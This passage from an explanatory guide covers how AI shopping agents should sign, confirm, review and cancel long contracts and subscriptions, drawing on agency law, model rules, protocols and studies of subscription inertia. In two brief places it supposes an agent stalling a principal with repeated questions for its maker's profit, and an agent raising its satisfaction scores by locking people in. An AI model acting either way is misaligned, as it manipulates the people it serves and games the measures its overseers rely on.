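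What she said when she signed is the third piece of evidence. When she signs, the agent should ask what might make her want to leave and which of those reasons it should resist. If she said in January that she would want a holiday by June and shouldn't have one, the June request is the temptation she warned about. If she said she would need the money back if she stopped looking for a house, the agent should check whether she has stopped. If she gives a reason she didn't mention at signing, the agent shouldn't count that much against it. Projection bias makes people bad at foreseeing changes in their tastes, so real changes often go unmentioned.

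These checks can disagree, and in some cases all of them mislead. A gambling addiction can last for years, so an agent that waits for the wish to gamble to pass may conclude that she has changed. During a long depression, she may want to cancel everything she used to enjoy, and the agent may never find a calm moment to ask her. Her original instruction may also have come from a mood, as it did on the January Sunday when she wanted two years of swimming. In that case, her "don't let me quit" deserves less weight than her settled wish to leave.

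If she stops asking, that doesn't prove she was only tempted either, since she may have given up because the agent kept questioning her. Sellers use delays and repeated questions to keep customers who want to leave. An agent could do the same in the name of her long-term interests, especially if its maker earns money from the deposit. So the agent should agree with her in advance on how long it will wait and how many questions it will ask, and then act on her answer.

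Some real changes can't wait a month, such as when a tenant needs to leave a violent partner or a saver needs money for an operation. When a delay could threaten the principal's health, safety or home, the agent should skip the test, pay the exit charge and release her. This will sometimes release someone who was only tempted, but she will usually lose only the charge and some savings, while a wrong refusal could do much more harm.

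## Getting authority and showing the lock-in before signing

A woman asks her AI agent for a new phone on a plan for no more than $60 a month. The agent finds one at $60 and signs for her. The contract runs for 36 months, so she has promised to pay $2,160, though nobody told her it would last three years. She probably can't get out of it by saying she never agreed to the length. The agent could have avoided this with a better mandate, the principal's recorded instruction on what the agent may agree to and within what limits. It could also have shown her the lock-in before signing.

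### When an agent's signature binds her

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a human agent can bind his principal if he has actual or apparent authority. He has actual authority if she told him he could sign. He has apparent authority if she led the other side to believe he could, for example by introducing him to her tenants as the person who handles her leases. He can then bind her even to a lease she privately told him not to sign.

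An AI agent fits this law badly. A language model isn't a legal person and can't consent to act for anyone, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. It also can't owe its principal a human agent's duties of loyalty and care, so those duties have to fall on someone else, such as the company that deploys it.

Recent rules avoid this difficulty by treating the AI system as a tool. One example is the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in 2024 for countries to copy. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid just because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, what the system does counts as the action of the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A surprising outcome alone doesn't change whose action it is.

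Article 8, which countries can leave out, lets her out of a contract if she could not reasonably have expected the agent's action and the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. The 36-month phone contract would probably meet neither condition, because such contracts are common and the phone company had no reason to think she wanted a shorter one. If the agent had ordered forty phones, both conditions would probably be met.

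Her position would also be better if the agent had sent the phone company an instruction that ruled out contracts over 12 months. The company would then find it hard to deny knowing that she didn't expect a 36-month contract. An agent should send the seller the customer's limit on contract length with the order, but not the highest price the customer would pay, since a seller that knows that price has less reason to offer a lower one.

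The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts proposals for legislators, adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants in April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that under Article 22, an assistant's action may not count as the consumer's if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. At that webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that this could be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, thought some of the rules might be so rigid that they hold back innovation.

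Article 6 is more useful before signing. It requires the assistant's supplier to provide a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let consumers opt out entirely. Under a confirmation model the assistant waits for the consumer to say yes, while under an objection model it goes ahead unless she says no. Silence is weak evidence that she wants a three-year contract, because she may not have seen the message. An agent should rely on silence only for contracts that are cheap to leave.

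These model rules bind nobody until a legislature adopts them, but every US state except New York already has a law on the subject, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Ohio's version, in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the terms.

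There is an exception for errors. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that a user may be able to avoid a transaction if she had no chance to prevent or correct an error, and that companies can't remove this protection in their terms. But the exception was written for people who make a mistake while dealing with a seller's system, such as typing 11 instead of 1. It less clearly covers a mistake by a user's own agent, and a term she dislikes may not be an error at all.

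In the European Union, a consumer who buys online must explicitly acknowledge that she is agreeing to pay, usually by pressing a button. Busch finds it unclear whether an agent can do this for her. If the seller fails to get a valid acknowledgement, the contract doesn't bind her, so the uncertainty could help her in a dispute, but it could also leave her without a phone number she has already given to everyone she knows. For a long contract, the agent should let her press the button herself.

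If the contract binds her and the agent went beyond her instructions, she may still have a claim against the company that runs the agent. The Model Law leaves such claims to other laws, and many companies try to exclude them in their terms of service. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts might refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on the user, but she can't count on that in a dispute over a phone bill.

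### Writing a mandate for long contracts

The instruction "no more than $60 a month" failed because it limited only the monthly price. A better mandate might read:

> Find me a phone and a plan for up to $60 a month. You may sign if I would owe no more than $1,300 in total, the minimum term is no longer than 12 months, and leaving would never cost more than $150, apart from what I still owe on the phone. Leaving all the contracts you sign for me must never cost more than $500 in total. Ask me about anything else. This permission ends on 31 January 2027.

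The limits on total cost, term and exit cost each stop contracts that the others would allow. The limit on total cost rules out the $2,160 contract. The 12-month limit rules out five years of cloud storage at $5 a month, which costs only $300 in total and $20 to leave but is easy to forget about. A one-year gym membership at $60 a month is within the limits on total cost and term, but the limit on exit cost rules it out if the gym demands all the remaining payments, because leaving after one month would then cost $660.

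The exit limit applies in every month because the cost of leaving can rise before it falls. The combined limit matters because ten contracts that each cost $140 to leave would all pass the $150 test, but leaving all ten would cost $1,400. The expiry date prevents the agent from acting next summer on what she wanted in December.

Limits like these may also come to matter in court. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains clauses that companies could use when their automated systems deal with one another. One version defines an unexpected outcome as an action that deviates from the parameters or objectives the user set. By that definition, the 36-month phone contract isn't unexpected if her only limit was $60 a month.

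The draft covers only business contracts, and the European Law Institute has not approved it. Under one of its options, a user who doesn't promptly tell the other side about an unexpected outcome has to accept it. A consumer's agent should guard against the same risk by having a separate program check each signed contract against the mandate on the same day. The agent is a poor choice for this check because if it misread the contract once, it may misread it again.

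Sellers could run the check too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a company compare its terms with the agent's mandate at the moment of decision, and refuse the transaction or refer it back to the customer if she never authorised it. If she had given the agent the better mandate, this check would have stopped the phone contract. However, a phone company that reads her mandate can't claim it didn't know her limits, so some sellers may prefer not to read it.

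### What the new protocols record

Agents and sellers' computers need a shared format, or protocol, to exchange this information. Two widely used protocols are the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents with each other, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects them with tools and data. According to *Anumati* (2026), both determine whether an agent may use a service, but not what the agent may do with the results or when it must tell its principal about the cost.

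Other protocols are designed for shopping, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). The Future of Privacy Forum says that protocols can give a seller the limits of an agent's authority to buy. That could prevent an agent from spending $80 when its user allowed $60. It wouldn't help with the phone contract unless those limits also covered the contract's length and exit cost.

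The Legal Context Protocol (LCP), a draft standard from this year, records the terms a seller offers and what an agent accepts. It also stops expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of someone who lets an agent book a vacation for under $3,000 and so has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it.

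How much Legal Context Protocol records depends on the level the seller chooses. Level 1 requires only a file on the seller's website with a link to the seller's terms. An agent that finds the terms and goes ahead with the purchase has accepted them. At a fuller level, the file also includes a hash, a short code computed from the terms, which changes if anyone edits them. The buyer has to sign before the purchase, and the file lists contacts, a returns process and a way to resolve disputes.

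Contract length and exit cost are not among the listed items, and there is no sign that the shopping protocols require sellers to state them separately. The Legal Context Protocol website says its rivals handle payments but don't record agreements. The website is promoting its own product, but a payment record alone wouldn't help much here. It could show that she approved $60 in December without showing that she owed 35 more payments.

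A good record can still be valuable. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* notes that people leave messages, drafts and signed copies when they make a deal, while records of deals between agents may be partial or missing. If the phone company later claims that the exit fee is higher, a hash of the original terms can help prove it wrong, though the same record would also prove that her agent accepted 36 months.

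A protocol could fill this gap by adding fields for the end of the minimum term and the cost of leaving in each month. Sellers already need both to send a final bill. Until sellers publish them in a standard form, the agent has to work them out from the contract.

### A notice that shows the lock-in

Before asking the principal to approve a long contract, the agent should give her a notice that fits on a phone screen. It should state what she will owe if nothing changes, the cost of leaving after 6, 12 and 24 months, the estimated chance that she will want to leave and the basis for that estimate, a flexible alternative and its price, and the next date when she can leave cheaply.

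In the phone example, suppose the $60 consists of $40 for service and $20 for the phone. If she leaves early, she pays $10 for each month left and the rest of the phone's price. She could instead buy the same phone for $720 and pay $46 a month for the same service, with no minimum term. The seller accepts returns without charge for 14 days. The notice would then look like this:

| Phone contract starting 15 December 2026 | |
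|---|---|
| Total if nothing changes | $2,160 over 36 months |
| Leaving after 6 months | $300 fee, plus $600 still owed on the phone |
| Leaving after 12 months | $240 fee, plus $480 still owed on the phone |
| Leaving after 24 months | $120 fee, plus $240 still owed on the phone |
| Chance you will want to leave early | 30% to 50%. About 12% of similar customers leave each year, and you have changed provider twice in ten years. |
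| Flexible alternative | Buy the phone for $720 and pay $46 a month. This costs $216 more over 36 months, but you can leave at any time. |
| Cheap dates to leave | Until 29 December 2026, then from 15 December 2029 |
| Which is cheaper? | This contract, if you keep it for at least 23 months |

The notice separates the fee from the phone debt because a single figure of $900 for leaving after six months would make the contract look much worse than it is.

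The last line comes from comparing her savings under the long contract with the fee for leaving early. She saves $6 for each month she stays and pays $10 for each month remaining when she leaves. After 22 months she has saved $132 and would pay $140 to leave, but after 23 months she has saved $138 and would pay $130.

With a 30% to 50% chance of wanting to leave, spread evenly over the three years, she can expect to keep the service for about 27 to 31 months. On average, the long contract is about $70 to $130 cheaper. The 36-month contract is therefore a reasonable choice for her, although it sounded alarming and breaks the 12-month limit in the better mandate. The agent should show her the notice and ask whether she wants to make an exception.

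The percentage is the least certain figure in the notice, so the agent should always give its basis. If she changed provider both times because she moved to places without a signal, and she has now bought a house, she can tell the agent that its estimate is too high. Even if she doesn't trust the forecast, she can compare the 23-month line with her own guess.

### Which disclosures people act on

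People ignore most of what sellers disclose. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visits to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Busch describes the related criticism that the long lists of information required by European consumer law overwhelm people instead of helping them decide.

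Short notices with personal figures have done better. Jeffrey Kling and colleagues tested one on older Americans with prescription drug insurance in *Comparison Friction* (2012). Some received a letter showing what their current plan and the cheapest plan would cost them, given the drugs they took. Others received a general letter directing them to a website with the same information. In the first group, 28% changed plans, compared with 17% in the second.

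Showing people the total cost over time can also help. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse worked with a payday lender to show some borrowers how many dollars in fees they would pay if they kept renewing a loan for up to three months. Those borrowers took out roughly a tenth fewer loans over the following months. This is the best reason to put $2,160 at the top of the notice instead of $60 a month.

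But not every clear figure changes behaviour. Since 2010, American credit card bills have had to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015) that the share of customers who paid that amount rose by less than one percentage point as a result. The figure appears every month on a bill full of other figures, which may be why so few people acted on it. An agent that attached a full notice to every small purchase might get the same result.

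None of these studies tested a forecast that the reader's own preferences will change. She may accept that half of similar customers leave and still think she won't. People predicted their reaction to illness more accurately after thinking about how they would adapt, so the agent could ask her to name what would make her leave before it shows her the percentage. Whether this works for phone contracts is unknown, but companies with millions of users could easily test it.

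### Why the agent should ask twice

A notice corrects her information but doesn't change her mood. Asking again a few days later can reach her in a different mood. The woman in the tent example longed for the mountains on one day in ten. Over twenty days, she had an 88% chance of buying the tent by mistake, because one yes was enough.

Now suppose that each time she says yes, her agent asks again on a later day, when her mood is unrelated to her mood on the first day. She buys the tent only if she is longing for the mountains both times, and the chance of that is 1 in 100 for each day she considers it. Over twenty days, the chance of a mistaken purchase is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

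The real benefit is probably smaller, because moods on nearby days are related. Enthusiasm that begins on New Year's Day may last for weeks, in which case asking again on January 4 won't reveal that it's temporary. Asking twice also doesn't account for slower changes, such as novelty wearing off. Three days is a reasonable minimum gap, but no study has established the best one.

Waiting to confirm a decision can cost more than it saves. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a user's yes to a gym contract comes from a passing mood, and that signing would then cost her $300. If asking her again later catches nine in ten of these cases, it saves her $54 on average. But if the gym offers a $100 discount that ends tonight, waiting also costs her $80 on average, because she loses the discount in the four out of five cases where she really wants the membership. The agent should then tell her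 about the trade-off and let her sign today.

If she has a right to withdraw, the agent can sign now to get the discount and ask the second question before the right expires. This is a good compromise, but she will already have the contract when she answers, which will bias her towards keeping it. When she would lose little by waiting, it is better to ask both questions before signing.

The second question can also produce a mistaken no, for instance if the agent asks when she is tired and can't imagine exercising. A mistaken no is easier to fix than a mistaken yes, because she only has to tell the agent she has changed her mind. The agent should show her the notice again with both options, since "Are you still sure?" encourages her to repeat her first answer.

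### When the agent needs a fresh yes

Busch suggests that the law might require a person to confirm again when a transaction exceeds a certain value or involves certain kinds of product. For long commitments, the cost of leaving is a better trigger for confirmation than the price. A $900 laptop that the buyer can return within a month needs less protection than a $40 subscription that she can't leave for two years. The table gives thresholds for the cost of leaving for someone on an average income, excluding debt on anything she keeps.

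| The most it could cost her to leave | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Under $50 | Signs within the mandate and tells her afterwards |
| $50 to $500 | Shows the notice and waits for a yes |
| Over $500, or any contract for her home or long-term savings | Shows the notice twice, at least three days apart, and needs a yes each time |

These amounts are judgements, and she should be able to change them. A student might want a second question at $200, while someone with a high income might not want one below $2,000. Even a cheap contract needs her approval if it exceeds a limit in her mandate.

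The agent should ask the user again before signing if the seller changes the price, the length or the exit terms, if more than a month has passed since she approved, or if the agent learns something that greatly changes the forecast. For example, if she approves a two-year gym contract on Monday and receives a job offer from another city on Wednesday, her approval is now weak evidence that she still wants the contract.

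One objection is that people use agents to avoid such questions. A person who has to read a notice and answer it twice might as well sign the contract herself. Too many questions could also make her less careful, because someone who approves thirty requests a week soon stops reading them. The agent would then have a record of her consent to terms she hadn't considered.

This is a good argument against asking about everything, but few purchases create much lock-in. Suppose the agent makes thirty purchases a month for her, and in a typical year six would cost more than $50 to get out of, including two that would cost more than $500. She would answer eight questions a year, compared with 360 if she had to approve every purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet users currently do.

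Each question also has to be worth her time. If she needs three minutes to read a notice and values her time at $20 an hour, a question costs her $1. If there is a 5% chance that she will say no, asking is worthwhile whenever a bad contract would cost her more than $20. Raising that threshold to $50 allows for the fact that each question leaves her with less attention for the next.

Delay is a harder problem in a busy rental market, where a flat may be gone in an afternoon, so the agent can get the first yes before it starts looking. On Monday it asks the renter whether she would sign a three-year lease with a $5,700 exit fee, and shows her a notice based on typical rents. When a suitable flat appears on Friday, it shows her the notice with that flat's figures. She gives her second yes within minutes, four days after the first.

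Some people will still want to hand over the whole decision. Someone who is ill or caring for a newborn may prefer an imperfect phone contract to another question. She should be able to turn off the agent's questions for a set period, but the agent should then sign only contracts that are cheap to leave. If the only new plan available has a $350 exit fee, the agent should keep her current plan and tell her why.

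## Reviewing, renewing and cancelling after signature

In the earlier language-course example, the monthly plan charged more per month for the freedom to cancel, so it was cheaper than the $480 annual plan only if the student cancelled soon after losing interest. If she has only an 18% chance each month of noticing the charge and cancelling once she has lost interest, her expected bill for the year is $489, and she may still be paying in the second year.

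The 18% figure is the average estimate from a study of American subscribers. It is consistent with the behavior of the gym members described earlier, who typically cancelled more than two months after their last visit. An agent can make the flexible plan worth its price, but only if it keeps managing the plan after signing.

### Cancellations when a bank card expires

Inertia means staying in a contract one no longer values, through inattention or because cancelling takes effort. It is hard to measure because a subscriber who keeps paying may still value the service. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, addressed this problem by studying what happens when a bank card is replaced because it has expired or gone missing. A subscription normally renews if the customer does nothing, but after the card is replaced it usually lapses unless the customer enters the new details.

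The researchers used records from a large American card network for 2017 to 2021, covering ten big monthly services, including entertainment, home security, retail goods and newspapers. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions whose holders got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. An average of 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, but 8% left each month around a card replacement. The true jump is larger because the records don't give the exact replacement date, which spreads the jump over two months.

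Some of these people might have moved the subscription to another card. But spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely once the new card arrived, so customers hadn't generally abandoned the account.

To work out what inertia is worth to sellers, Einav and colleagues built two models. Both describe a subscriber's changing tastes with the same equation:

vₜ = ρ × vₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here vₜ is what the service is worth to her in month t minus its price, εₜ is a random change that month, and ρ is how much of last month's value carries over. For most of the services ρ was close to 1, so tastes changed in no particular direction. For two of them it was nearer 0.8, so subscribers' enthusiasm wore off.

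In the inattention model, a subscriber who no longer thinks the service is worth its price has only a probability λ of considering whether to cancel in an ordinary month, but she always considers it when her card changes. The average λ was 0.18, ranging from 0.045 to 0.50 across the services. In the switching-cost model, she considers every month whether to cancel, but cancelling takes effort. When her card changes, staying takes the same effort instead.

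The two models fit the data about equally well. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more, partly because nearly 90% of people in one survey underestimated what they spent on subscriptions.

They then simulated ten years of payments with and without inertia. Inertia raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87% when modelled as inattention and 120% when modelled as switching costs. The increase ranged from 14% to 230% across services in the first model and from 17% to 259% in the second. Subscribers to the service with the largest effect paid for an average of 14.2 months, while attentive subscribers would have paid for 3.9. For the service with the smallest effect, the figures were 23.8 and 20.4 months, so an agent would save those subscribers little.

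Inertia also cost some people more than others. Among customers who had taken a cash advance on their card, an expensive way to borrow, inattention raised revenue by an average of 227%.

Einav and colleagues also simulated a rule that would end a subscription unless the customer actively renewed it at fixed intervals. The table shows roughly how much of the extra revenue this rule would eliminate.

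| Customer must actively renew every | If the cause is inattention | If the cause is switching costs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 8% | 8% |
| 12 months | 23% | 23% |
| 6 months | 45% | 48% |
| 3 months | 68% | 75% |

A yearly check would therefore leave about three-quarters of the problem unsolved. These figures depend on the same people signing up at the same prices whatever the rule, and a second study gives reason to doubt that they would.

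### People who see it coming

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, studied people before they subscribed. Between May and August 2018, a large European newspaper showed trial offers to about 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall. It randomly assigned readers offers for trials that either became paid subscriptions unless they cancelled or ended unless they renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were either free or cost €0.99. Afterwards everyone faced the same prices, which reached €34.99 a month after two months.

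During the trial period, about 22 in every 10,000 readers offered automatic renewal took out a subscription of any kind, 35% fewer than the 34 in 10,000 among readers not offered it. Over the trial and the following 20 months, automatic renewal left the newspaper with 23% fewer subscribers in total.

Automatic renewal did retain the people who accepted it. For several months after the trial, readers offered it spent up to 38% more days subscribed than the others, though the difference disappeared within about a year. Many of these subscribers weren't reading. Of 85 people still subscribed after a two-week auto-renewing trial, about half never visited the site in the following two weeks, compared with 9% of the 75 who had actively renewed. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the contract, since people who actively renewed had to be keen enough to do so.

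Miller and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns. It classes 46% of readers as inert, with an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. About 92% of the inert readers know this about themselves and allow for it when they decide whether to subscribe. The 92% figure is less certain than the drop in sign-ups, because Stanford Graduate School of Business, describing an earlier version of the paper, put the share of people unaware of their inertia at over 40%.

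The two studies found similar inertia among people who had already subscribed. The card customers failed to consider cancelling in 82% of months, and the inert newspaper readers failed to cancel in 85%. But the studies cover different people, because the card records omit anyone who refuses a trial knowing that she forgets to cancel. Inertia can therefore double the revenue from existing subscribers even though automatic renewal gains the seller little overall. The newspaper earned only about 2.5 cents more per reader from automatic renewal, and by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

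Inertia leads the person to pay for things she no longer wants, and to turn down trials she would have enjoyed because she doesn't trust herself to end them. A reliable agent can prevent both problems. It can often make an auto-renewing contract end by itself by giving notice on the day it signs. At this newspaper, a customer who cancelled kept her access until the end of the billing period, but another seller may cut off a trial as soon as the customer cancels, so the agent should check the terms before giving notice.

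### A routine for reviewing contracts

When it signs, the agent should set a review date about three weeks before each notice deadline. That leaves time to ask the principal, ask again if her answer seems to reflect a bad day, compare rival providers and get written confirmation. The specimen gym contract had a notice deadline of 1 November 2028, so its review would fall on 11 October. If she can leave a contract in any month, it has no notice deadline, so the agent has to choose the review dates itself. A review every three months is reasonable in the first year, when novelties wear off, and every six months after that.

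Between reviews, the agent can watch for signs that the person's preferences are changing. The most useful sign is a change in how much they use the service compared with the same time in earlier years. Complaints help too, though a complaint about price or quality is a reason to negotiate or switch and only weak evidence about whether they still want the service. Events such as a new job across town matter even before usage changes. Any of these signs is a reason to bring the review forward if the person can act on the answer. For example, if leaving in August would cost as much as staying until December, asking in August would only take up their time.

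The agent needs access to personal records to see most of this. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) points out that agents work better the more personal data people share, from emails to bank accounts. Someone who prefers not to share that data can still use the fixed review dates, which require only the contract.

At the review, the agent should state the facts and ask whether she would sign today: "You have swum twice since June. Another year costs $550. Would you join at that price?" Asking whether she wants to "keep" her membership would play on people's attachment to what they already own. Her answer points to one of four actions:

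- **Renew** if she would sign again and the price is competitive. A new fixed term is a new commitment, so it needs a fresh forecast and a fresh notice of the lock-in.
- **Renegotiate** if she wants the service but is paying too much or for more than she needs.
- **Switch** if a rival would save her more than the exit cost and the trouble of moving.
- **Cancel** if she wouldn't sign again and leaving costs less than staying. The agent should then check the next few card statements, in case the charges continue.

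### One subscription over eighteen months

Suppose the principal wants to learn the piano with an app. The subscription costs $20 a month for the first six months, then renews for six months at a time at $26 a month unless she gives 14 days' notice.

| Date | What the agent knows | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The first deadline for notice is 16 June | It signs and sets a review for 26 May |
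| 26 May 2027 | She takes 11 lessons a month, and a rival app costs $21 | She wants to go on, and the agent negotiates the renewal price down to $22 |
| August 2027 | She is travelling and takes no lessons | It does nothing, because she has to pay until December anyway |
| 26 November 2027 | She has taken one lesson this month and is working late | She hopes to start again in March, and the agent gives notice |
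| 1 March 2028 | Her work has calmed down | She restarts on a monthly plan at $30 with no minimum term |
| 20 May 2028 | She has taken no lessons for five weeks | She says she prefers the guitar, and the agent cancels before the June charge |

By asking her four questions, the agent keeps her total to $342: $120 for the first term, $132 for the second and $90 for the three months in spring. Without the reviews, she would have paid $432 by the end of June 2028, and another renewal would have committed her to $156 more.

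The November decision was the least obvious, because she meant to come back. Renewing would have cost $132. Cancelling and then paying monthly from March to June would have cost $120, so cancelling was cheaper even if she returned and stayed. If the monthly plan had cost $40, those four months would have cost $160, and the agent should have cancelled only if it estimated her chance of returning at less than about 83%.

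### When cancelling is the mistake

An agent that looks only for waste will cancel things its principal still needs, for example by mistaking a lull for a loss of interest. In the 25 months that Einav and colleagues observed, payments to the same service resumed on about a fifth of the card accounts where they had stopped for two months or more. Some account holders probably planned the break, since cancelling a film service between favourite series costs nothing if the price stays the same.

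Cancelling during a lull in use can lose money if rejoining costs more than staying. Say a gym member expects to be too busy to swim for three months. Cancelling would save her $120 in fees. To return, she would have to pay a $60 joining fee and, because the gym has withdrawn her old rate, $10 a month more for at least a year. Returning would therefore cost her at least $180, so she should cancel only if her chance of returning is below two-thirds.

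Low use can also be a poor guide to value. A year without a claim doesn't show that an insurance policy was worthless, and if she has fallen ill since buying health or life cover, she may be unable to replace it at any reasonable price. She might also pay $10 a month for a service that lets her phone a doctor at night. If she used it twice last year and each call saved her a $150 visit to a clinic, it saved her $300 and cost $120. The agent should estimate what she would lose without such contracts instead of relying on how often she uses them.

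For a newspaper, low use is better evidence that the principal no longer wants the subscription, though some people subscribe to help the paper survive. The agent should also find out who else uses an account, because a film service that the principal hasn't opened since spring may be her daughter's favourite.

The costliest mistakes involve giving up terms that nobody offers any more, such as a flat at an old rent or a deposit opened when interest rates were higher. The person can't get these terms back once she gives them up, so the agent should ask her to confirm twice, at least three days apart, as it would before a large new contract.

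### When the agent may cancel unasked

Several products now cancel subscriptions for people. The American finance app Rocket Money launched an AI agent called Rowan in August, built on Anthropic's models. According to the app's owner, Rocket Companies (2026), if a user signs up for a free month of streaming and doesn't watch anything, Rowan texts her three weeks later to ask whether she wants to keep it. If she replies "cancel", Rowan contacts the service, cancels the trial and tells her when it has finished. It can also detect that a user is paying for two HBO subscriptions and offer to cancel one.

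Rowan doesn't cancel unasked. Rocket Money's *Put your money at ease, with Rowan* promises that anything touching a user's money waits for her approval, every time. That is a sensible rule for a new product, but it lets inertia back in whenever she ignores a text. A principal could reasonably give her agent more freedom, on these conditions:

- Her mandate allows it to cancel this type of contract.
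- She could restart within a few days at the same price.
- Nobody else uses the account, and cancelling deletes nothing she might want.
- The agent has clear evidence, such as a duplicate, her own earlier statement that she wanted only the trial, or months without use followed by two unanswered messages.

The agent should tell the user at once what it has cancelled and how she can get it back. Without her approval, it should never cancel her insurance, medical services, housing or phone number, or release savings that she locked up on purpose.

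The user's silence is harder to handle when a contract is about to renew for another year, because an agent that does nothing has in effect signed a one-year contract without her agreement. If leaving after renewal would cost more than $50, the agent should give notice to cancel, unless the contract is one it must never cancel unasked or has terms she couldn't get again. She should agree to this default when she first signs, so that it doesn't surprise her.

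### How sellers respond

General-purpose agents can find savings too. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as more proactive than a typical chatbot. A retired man in Houston told NPR that when he asked Muse to clear out old emails, it also suggested a way to save $50. Sellers that depend on forgetful customers have reason to worry about such agents.

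Sellers can make it harder for software to cancel, just as some companies already block agents from making purchases. This may not work for long. Rocket Companies says that when Rowan encounters an unusual cancellation process, it finds a way through and then uses it for every other customer. Sellers can also offer discounts to customers who try to leave. An agent should welcome those discounts only for things its principal wants, not for an app she never opens.

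Another response is to stop selling subscriptions. PYMNTS reports that some providers are moving to charges of a few cents per use, which agents can pay through new systems from companies such as Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. A similar product, a €2 day pass, was the most popular at the newspaper in the experiment. It is cheaper than the full monthly price for anyone who reads on 17 days a month or fewer. Paying per use leaves no subscription to forget to cancel, and it suits people whose interest comes and goes. It would be a poor fit for a gym member who goes more often because a membership makes each extra visit free.

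Sellers could also replace monthly plans with long contracts and exit fees. An agent can remember to cancel when a person would forget, but it can't release them from a valid two-year contract. If sellers do this, checks before signing will matter more than reviews afterwards.

Prices may rise as well. Sellers can afford cheap trials and low monthly fees partly because some customers go on paying after they lose interest. Suppose two subscribers each want a $10-a-month service for six months. One cancels on time and pays $60, while the other forgets to cancel for another year and pays $180, so the seller collects $240. If agents cancel promptly for both, the seller has to charge $20 a month to collect the same amount, and each customer pays $120. The forgetful customer saves $60, and the careful one pays $60 more because she has lost her subsidy. At the new price, a third customer who has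 no agent and forgets for just as long would pay $360.

The price would probably rise by less than this, because rivals would undercut a seller that doubled its price and some customers would leave. A service that people trust themselves to cancel should also attract more of them, as the newspaper's self-ending trials did. How much a seller needs to recover depends on how much it earns from inertia now. The newspaper would lose little, but the service whose revenue more than tripled through inattention would almost certainly have to change how it does business. Neither study measured how sellers would change their prices, a limitation that Einav and colleagues acknowledge.

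The subsidy is hard to defend as fair, since the customers who had taken cash advances were paying the most towards it. A possible price rise doesn't justify an agent leaving its principal paying for something she doesn't want, because one cancellation won't change the price. But the possibility of a rise does make an old price more valuable. If cheap introductory offers disappear, an agent that cancels a $10 subscription while its principal isn't using it may find that the same service costs $15 when she wants it back.

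## Testing whether an agent commits well

A fair record of an agent's commitments counts both the contracts that bound its principal for too long and those that gave her more flexibility than she needed. At the end of a year, an agent might tell her that it saved her $400 by cancelling four subscriptions. But she may also have paid $150 to leave one of them, restarted two others at higher prices, and spent the year on a monthly phone plan when a contract would have been cheaper.

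### What to count

Three kinds of loss are in dollars, so an agent can add them up:

- what she paid for months in which she no longer wanted the thing, minus anything she still got out of it
- the charges she paid for leaving early
- what a longer contract would have saved her, if she wanted the thing for long enough to make it cheaper

The total is roughly what she lost by not knowing the future. The hardest part is working out when she lost interest, because bank records only show when she stopped paying. The agent can estimate the date from her usage and her answers at each review.

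No agent can get this total down to zero. For the language student with a drift rate of 8% a month, the monthly plan was the right choice and cost $395 on average. An agent that knew when each student would quit would always pick the cheaper plan and pay $344 on average. About 47% of these students want lessons for ten months or more, which makes the $480 annual plan cheaper in hindsight. An agent that correctly chose the monthly plan for every student would look wrong almost half the time. It is fairer to compare the agent's choice with the best one available on the day of signing.

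Counting correct choices can also mislead. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) gives an example in which three options are worth 100, 99 and 0 to a buyer. An agent that picks the best option 90% of the time and the worthless one otherwise gets her 90 on average. An agent that picks the best option only 80% of the time, and the second-best otherwise, gets her 99.8. Tests should therefore measure how much value the person loses from each mistake.

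The agent's forecasts should be scored separately, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. If the agent gives a 30% chance that its principal will want to leave within a year, it scores 0.49 if she does and 0.09 if she doesn't, and a lower average is better. If 12% of customers want to leave each year, an agent that forecasts 12% for everyone averages about 0.106. An agent that claims to know its principal should beat that. One person signs too few contracts to test this, so the company has to pool many users' results. It should also record everyone who wanted to leave, including those who stayed.

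### Why her own verdict can mislead

The company could ask her a year later whether she is glad she signed. She knows things that don't appear on any bill, such as how much she hated the noise from the bar. But she may judge the choice by how it turned out rather than by whether it was sensible when she made it.

Her preferences may also have adapted to the contract. In the poster experiment described earlier, students who couldn't swap their poster came to like it more. If the same happens with leases, an agent could raise its satisfaction scores by locking people in.

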